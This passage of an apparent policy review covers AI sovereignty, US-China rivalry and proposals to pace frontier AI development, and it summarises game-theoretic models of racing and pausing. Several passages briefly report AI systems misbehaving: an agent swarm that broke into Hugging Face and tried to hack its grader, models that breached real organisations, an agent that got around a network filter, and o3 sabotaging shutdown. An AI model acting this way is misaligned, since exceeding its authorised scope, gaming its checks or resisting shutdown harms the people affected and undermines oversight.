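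### Full independence or managed dependence

Späth, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes from these dependencies that "full-stack" sovereignty is implausible for virtually every state. He divides AI competition in two. The United States and China compete for the frontier, where he thinks being second brings a growing strategic loss. All other states compete over the terms of their dependence and how well they use the AI they can get.

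His advice depends on how many suppliers each layer has. Where several companies compete, as in cloud computing, a government can bargain or divide its purchases. Where there is only one supplier, it must accept the terms or do without. A government should first decide what it wants AI for, because running an existing model for public services needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. Open-weight models, which he says catch up with closed ones within three to six months, are good enough for most of what governments want to do.

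Späth defines full sovereignty as autonomous control of every layer, which makes it look especially unrealistic. Even the United States doesn't have it, because it depends on TSMC and ASML. If sovereignty meant being able to cope when a supplier withdraws, many countries could achieve some of it. His two-contest scheme also leaves unclear why China should lose so much by coming second if followers can match the frontier within months. He could reply that a few months matter in war, but he says that most military uses of AI don't need a frontier model.

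Supporters of sovereign AI now have a real case of a supplier withdrawing access. On 12 June 2026, a US order barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had released them only three days earlier. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that revealed minor software flaws.

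Whichever account was right, the order covered citizens of allied countries, who had no warning. The US government is not the only source of this risk. Al Majalla reports that OpenAI soon imposed restrictions of its own, and that in July Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced Chinese AI.

The episode is a better argument for a backup than for a national frontier model. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and a ministry that lost Fable could also have switched to an open-weight model on computers in its own country. But that backup would get steadily worse if the leading developers stopped publishing their weights or found a way to prevent distillation. Späth himself warns that countries relying on open models would then be stranded. A country that can train its own models is partly protected against this, even if its models are normally a year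 or two behind. It may also get better terms from foreign suppliers because it can credibly threaten to leave.

A state that keeps its AI at home also risks losing it in an attack, and in wartime it may have more control over computers abroad. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. In September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Estonia guards against such losses by keeping copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. Gulf officials have discussed similar "digital embassies", but no Gulf state has one yet.

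### Rivalry and state-building in four countries

Wang, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, asked whether competition over AI makes governments stronger. He adapted the historian Charles Tilly's theory that European states built tax systems and bureaucracies because they had to fight wars. In Wang's version, leaders who see a sharp rivalry over AI invest more in the state's capacity to compete.

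One study compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official documents and leaders' statements since 2017. It traced how each country's leaders described AI competition, then assessed the state's ability to direct companies, obtain money and data, provide resources such as research networks and training, and gather information for policy.

| Country | Directing companies | Raising resources | Providing services | Gathering information |
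|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| France | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Brazil | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Singapore | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Wang found that all four governments had expanded their abilities, and that those whose leaders saw a sharper rivalry had done more. Singapore's leaders described AI as a matter of survival for a small island without natural resources, and Wang estimates that the country planned about $10 billion of financing. Brazil, a much larger economy with no serious regional rival, planned about $4 billion.

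The comparison does not establish that perceived rivalry caused the difference. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their AI capacity, so he has no case where leaders saw little competition and did nothing. Singapore is also far richer per person than Brazil and had long experience of digital government. Wang uses policy documents as evidence both of what leaders believed and of what they built, so the two are likely to match. The American rating for raising resources relies on Stargate, which was to use mostly private money.

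Still, his account suggests one way the US-China rivalry could spread. If leaders elsewhere conclude from it that AI is a matter of national survival, they may start their own programmes even though neither superpower threatens them.

### Racers, customers and mediators

National AI programmes outside the leading pair have added few competitors at the frontier. Späth considers Mistral's the only leading model from outside the United States and China. National models in countries such as South Korea and Singapore mainly serve local languages and needs, so they give OpenAI or DeepSeek little reason to hurry. A stronger third developer would matter more, because it could keep advancing if the leading pair agreed to slow down.

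The Gulf states probably affect the race more by backing existing competitors than by competing themselves. If Ferguson is right that money and physical supply are the main limits on the race, Gulf funds ease the first limit and Gulf power stations ease the second. The UAE's campus lets American companies expand when they cannot get enough electricity at home. American officials may welcome this expansion as a way to extend the US lead over China, but it also lets American companies compete harder with each other.

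A customer's influence depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. When a country commits its public services to one side for many years, both sides have a reason to rush to win the contract first. They have less reason to rush if the country can switch, because a supplier that loses this year can try again next year with a cheaper or more reliable product. US licence rules push countries towards long commitments to one side, while open-weight models make switching easier.

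Some states have also acted as mediators. In November 2023 the United Kingdom brought the United States and China together at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. Such meetings give rivals a place to talk, but a host can do little to change their reasons for racing unless it has something both need.

Countries with large data centres may be able to help verify an agreement to limit AI development, if the leading pair ever made one. Each of the pair would want to know whether the other was training models abroad, and the records of chips and electricity use that Malaysia plans to collect could help them find out. But China's government might not trust those records, because Malaysia is introducing its disclosure rules to help enforce American restrictions on Chinese companies.

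## The case for companies and states slowing down together

A company or government may want everyone to slow AI development but have good reason not to go first. If it slows down alone, it loses customers or security to competitors who carry on, and dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. Slowing down together would preserve competitors' relative positions and give researchers more time to make the systems safer. Supporters of pacing therefore look for arrangements that would give competitors enough confidence in each other to do this.

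Pacing is different from pausing. In 2026 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi argues that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to a far greater acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour, and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine. If they are right, the two sides disagree more about how far to let AI systems speed up AI research than about today's speed.

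### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

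He had thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents.
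2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would raise legal problems, so the companies would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step matters for the second, because a company has little reason to keep a promise to slow down if it cannot tell whether its competitors are keeping theirs.

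*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described four ways for developers to stop when a model fails a safety test. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance on when to stop, or share one auditor and all stop if any company's model failed. The fourth way was for the law to require both the tests and the pause. Amodei's evaluators resemble the shared auditor, but a bad finding at one company would not automatically stop the others.

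In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also conceded that Anthropic's strategy has conflicting effects, since a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry but also makes everyone else go faster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that a company can also raise standards from second place. Amodei admits this but thinks the effect is weaker.

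Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower development. The leading company loses less than its competitors if everyone keeps their position. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

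### How rivals and governments responded

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

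Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide for itself when to wait. That works when a company loses little by waiting, but the argument for coordination is about cases where it would lose a lot.

Trump called the essay's warnings "a hoax" and Beijing called them "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Part of Beijing's hostility probably comes from the rest of Amodei's plan. He wants China to cooperate on safety, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he still backs chip controls and wants to stop unauthorised distillation. Chinese leaders could easily read this as an offer of a joint slowdown that would keep China permanently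 behind.

### What companies have done alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company best known for caution had apparently decided that a promise to stop alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. The new condition makes restraint least likely in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

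Yet both leading companies stopped some work that summer. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

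OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, and resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

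These pauses disprove the strongest version of the argument, that no company can stop unless its competitors do. But each company was reacting to failures in its own systems, so it had reasons to stop whatever others did. Competitors did not pause, and both companies kept releasing other products. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after describing its pauses, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies could withstand a pause of a few weeks, but the year or two that Amodei wants would be much harder to withstand.

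On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on speed, so a company can pass every audit and still develop AI as fast as its chips allow. But an auditor can tell competitors whether a company follows its own safety rules, which would be useful if the companies later agreed to slow down.

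### Washington and Beijing

The third step in Amodei's plan depends on the American and Chinese governments. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology. They described the dialogue differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

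Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes his account alongside a Xinhua passage that describes a broader but vaguer appeal by Xi rather than an agreement. According to Xinhua, China's official news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

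The military promise goes further than one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a human had approved a particular strike, and neither promise requires either country to train its models more slowly.

Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, though he said people had to be careful with the technology's few bad elements. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the two sides had still not settled the details of the incident channel. GZERO Media quotes the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd as saying that China wants such meetings to be "minimalist, completely scripted and producing zero outcomes". Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before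 the meeting.

The incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If a runaway AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. To slow development, the two governments would need to agree on much harder questions, such as what counts as an unsafe system and what to do about one. Their leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

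### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes full precautions. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states equally.

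A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, which ranges from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be larger than 1. The other two inputs are the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When uncertainty is high, a sprint improves a state's chances less.

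Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, though some of those wins end in catastrophe. The paper's formulas then give three outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
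- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In this example, a state that loses safely gets 0, so a C of 1.6 means that the gap between losing control and defeat is somewhat larger than the gap between defeat and victory. Leaders who took human extinction seriously would put C well above 1.6. But they would then be in the middle range, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

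The two thresholds also drop, to about 0.8 and 5.9, if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7. Evidence that no lead would be decisive is therefore also evidence that a moratorium is easier to reach.

Suppose instead that one state is clearly ahead and would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's restraint gives it a chance to overtake. Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other. A moratorium between unequal states therefore depends mainly on how much the weaker one fears losing control.

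Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear it, citing opinion polls, open letters, the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order on AI safety. This is weak evidence that the people who would have to sign an agreement fear it. Trump has revoked the order, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters and polling.

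The model's "pause" is also closer to a slow, careful race, since one state still safely obtains superintelligence. The thresholds therefore don't apply directly to a permanent ban, under which neither state would obtain it. Each state also chooses only once, so the model can't be used to judge whether a pause would last.

### How long an agreement could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, sought a test for plans such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. His test depends on how long one country has to react if the other secretly restarts.

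He assumes a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan sets the numbers so that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

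A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without the follower overtaking it. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A one-year pause cuts the risk to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and to 27 per cent if both countries do. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, and a two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability. If the follower's programme remains dangerous after that, the risk with a two-year joint pause is 79 per cent.

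A joint pause becomes harder to protect against cheating as it goes on. Both countries stop improving their models during the pause, but Gan assumes their compute keeps doubling every six months. A country that cheats in the second year therefore has far more compute than one that cheats at the start, so it catches up faster and its rival has less time to notice and respond.

He then adds the incentives to cheat. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time. A country caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, a country can expect to gain no more from cheating than from cooperating. To keep the chance that high as the available time shrinks, the countries must monitor each other more intensively, and eventually the cost of monitoring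 exceeds what they gain from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, well short of Plan A's five years. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in responding to a violation would cut the period to 10.9 months. If both countries also made a verifiable commitment to the same amount of safety research, cooperation would last 25.5 months because a safer pause is worth more to them.

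A larger gap between the countries gives the leader more time to respond, so an agreement needs less monitoring and lasts longer than one between near equals. But if the leader would also gain more from an open race, the follower loses less by cheating. When the leader's expected share of control in a race rises from 50 to 60 per cent, cooperation lasts only 2.9 months. Amodei's combination of chip controls and cooperation could therefore lengthen an agreement or make China unwilling to keep one.

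Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Not every government would accept his standard of deterrence, since a country that cheated would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. He also treats briefly overtaking a paused leader as decisive, although in his own scenario the leader could restart on schedule and still finish first.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that compute keeps growing. An agreement could slow that growth by limiting new chips and data centres as well as training. This would place a much heavier burden on the companies that make the chips and the investors who pay for them than limits on training alone would.

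### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any agreement, citing German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China has more to gain from a slowdown because it is behind.

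They also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. In their view, inspectors cannot count or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They therefore argue that the United States should deny China chips, tools, cloud access and expertise, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

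The point about uses is sound, and it applies to the promise about military decisions in Shenzhen. A pause on training is easier to check because inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. Under Plan A, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and allow training runs only in audited ones.

Dodge and Hochberg also rely on tracking chips. They think Washington could do it well enough to keep chips from China against its will, even though they describe smuggling and cloud rentals that get around the present controls. Counting chips should be easier for inspectors whom China had agreed to admit, though they would still have to find any that China made at home and did not declare.

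The Soviet record gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it in about three years. Russia broke that treaty too, but only long after the inspections had ended.

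Inspections carry a security risk that Gan leaves out of his model, though he cites work on it by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is idle also learns where it is and how well its owner protects it. Gan's example also leaves out improvements in training methods, which reduce the number of chips that a secret project needs. Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites as the pause went on.

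Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with supporters of pacing about how to respond to AI systems that resist control. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. They take this as a reason to keep advanced AI from adversaries. But a system that resists its own developers is also dangerous in American hands, and denying chips to China does not reduce that danger. If leaders in both countries came to see it as greater than the danger from each other, each would gain from the other's restraint, and China would have a reason to comply that Dodge and Hochberg do not consider.

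## Whether rivalry makes companies develop faster and less safely

Supporters of pacing assume that rivalry makes companies develop AI faster and less carefully than they would if they could decide together. Nobody can test this by rerunning the industry with fewer competitors, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of competing developers, and a little from experiments in which people or language models play a simplified race. Rivalry can have this effect in all the main models, but the models differ on how large the effect is and on whether it helps if competitors know more about each other.

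### A race in which each team chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

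A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a safe winner as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows, and chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with three.

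The danger grows if every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then takes just enough risk that the runner-up would rather lose than take the even bigger risks needed to win. A leader that is ahead by Δ therefore picks a safety level of Δ/e. When μ and e are 1, the average lead between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. With three teams, the average lead is a quarter and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. A leader that knows a rival is close behind drops nearly all its precautions, and close races are common.

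These results depend on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If differences in skill are large (a high μ), carelessness rarely changes who wins, and the teams take full precautions. The model does not include time, so it cannot measure the speed of development. Only the winner's system can do harm in the model. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does or make a promise that depends on it.

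### Gan's racing condition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies' choices over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later system less dangerous, so a company that takes longer to reach a given capability usually reaches it more safely.

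Gan defines the *value of a month*, V, as the hazard that one more month of delay removes. He measures V in cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant. If V is 1 per cent, another month of delay lowers H by 0.01.

Suppose a company speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Its system accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of companies, so the industry's hazard rises by V/N. A catastrophe would destroy every company's future profits, but the company counts only the threat to its own. The threat to the other companies' profits, which it ignores, is the *hazard externality*.

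In return, the company's profits arrive a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. Its odds of winning the *contested prize*, the profit that goes only to the leader, also improve. That is worth κ(N − 1)Π / [N(Π + NB)] as a share of what it expects to earn. The company stops accelerating when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

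| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing companies | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate | 0.0025 |
| κ | How much a head start matters: each month multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
| Π | The contested prize | 3B |
| B | What each company keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe | B |

The first term is 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075 and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 3B/6B = 0.075, which add up to 0.0825, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A company keeps accelerating as long as a month's delay would remove less hazard than that.

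If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, they all arrive at the same time and none can win the prize by being faster. The companies as a group also count all the hazard they create, so they would accept another month of delay if it removed hazard worth just r, or 0.25 per cent. Each company on its own would refuse a month of delay that removed 5 per cent, even though the benefit would be 20 times what the industry lost by waiting.

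| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
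| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The 69 months follow from these scenario inputs, so neither the 18 months nor the 69 is an estimate of what real companies are doing or would do. The model therefore can't be evidence that companies race. It is more useful for exploring what could explain companies racing that fast despite that much danger, if they did.

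In the baseline, impatience and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent, so the contested prize must account for the rest. If Gan removes the prize's reward for speed first, this closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But if he first makes each company count all of its own hazard, removing the reward for speed closes only another 39 per cent of the gap. The reward for speed and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

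The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the contested prize explains 44 per cent of the gap on average, down from 65 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, he doesn't need the prize to explain why companies would spend more than half their compute on research, because impatient companies that ignore part of the hazard would do so anyway. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but if the risk is that low, rivalry for the lead deserves less of the blame.

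The common rule nearly halts research by limiting its share to 0.06 per cent, and progress continues only because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. The rule maximises the companies' joint profits, which leave out customers' losses from waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. It also binds every company in the model, which includes no foreign companies.

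### More rivals, published findings and safety audits

Adding companies raises the threshold for racing because each company bears a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold rises from 5.0 per cent a month for two companies to 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four.

This result assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many companies there are. If each new company instead adds its own full hazard, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three companies and slightly weaker with four or five. Each company might then race less hard, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples because the number of dangerous systems grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different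 mechanism, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

One of Gan's results seems to contradict the usual worry about openness. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without being forced to. No company could get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems, so the company would bear the full effect of the hazard it added.

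In practice, openness is very different. A developer that publishes a model's weights months after training it has already had its head start, and it usually keeps its methods and its next model private. Gan leaves out that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. A government that wants to keep a national lead would therefore have a strong reason to forbid the kind of openness that would slow its own companies.

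Safety rules that do not limit speed reduce risk less when companies respond by developing faster. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing companies would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most they could. Risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule would cut it to 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, can reduce risk without slowing the race.

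One company slowing down alone also reduces risk only a little. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. Risk falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would bring.

### When companies can watch each other and respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, get a more hopeful result from a model in which two companies can change speed at any time.

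In their model, the *safety threshold* is how capable AI can be without any risk of disaster. It rises at a constant speed g, which is a fraction of the companies' top speed. Once the more capable company's AI passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it becomes more likely the further the AI gets above the threshold. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's AI improves.

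If both companies race, they develop at full speed forever. If both pace, they advance along the threshold at speed g and take no risk. Racing makes their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, and when both improve equally their profits grow at the net rate α − β. Racing together therefore brings extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh compare this with the *effective hazard*, λeff, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

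λeff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this level, pacing cannot last, because either company would do better by racing forever. Companies that think the danger to their profits is small will race even if they can see everything their rival does.

Above a higher threshold, (1 − g)α, a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. This threshold leaves out β because a company that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's growth. Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one happens depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

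One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both companies would earn more by pacing. Yet a leader that slows down until a committed racer catches up earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing, which is enough to keep the race going. When the hazard is between the two thresholds, warnings that a rival will never slow down can therefore help cause a race.

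Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival learns of a breakthrough only after a delay, L. A company that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot close the gap. When the risk is moderate, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. When the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last however long the delay is, because neither company would want to race even in secret.

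Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about rivals increases risk, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. The findings differ because a team that chooses only once can use the information only to decide how many precautions to drop, while a company that can respond later can use it to check that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Outside evaluators who reveal a company's internal progress are therefore most useful once companies have an agreement or expectation of restraint to enforce. Without one, companies might only learn from the same reports how close the race is.

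Fudenberg and Koh's hopeful result depends on both companies knowing where the safety threshold is, and on the threshold rising at the same speed whatever they do. In reality, nobody knows how capable AI can safely be, and a company can cut its safety research. With more than two companies, it may also be harder for each to keep expecting restraint from the others. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies care only about profits, and managers who also worried about harm to the public would be more willing to pace development.

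### Adding the state

Gan's model does not include governments, but his racing condition can help show how they might affect companies' speed. A government could enlarge the prize, for example by reserving a large contract for the leading company (foreign sales could have the same effect). Doubling the prize, Π, from 3B to 6B would raise the baseline threshold from 8.3 to about 10.8 per cent a month, which is above the level at which Gan's four companies spend everything they can on research.

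The same support can have the opposite effect if every company gets it. Suppose the government promises to buy from all three companies, whoever leads, and this doubles B while Π stays the same. The threshold falls to about 5.8 per cent, because each company has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain by coming first. By this reasoning, who gets public money matters at least as much as the amount.

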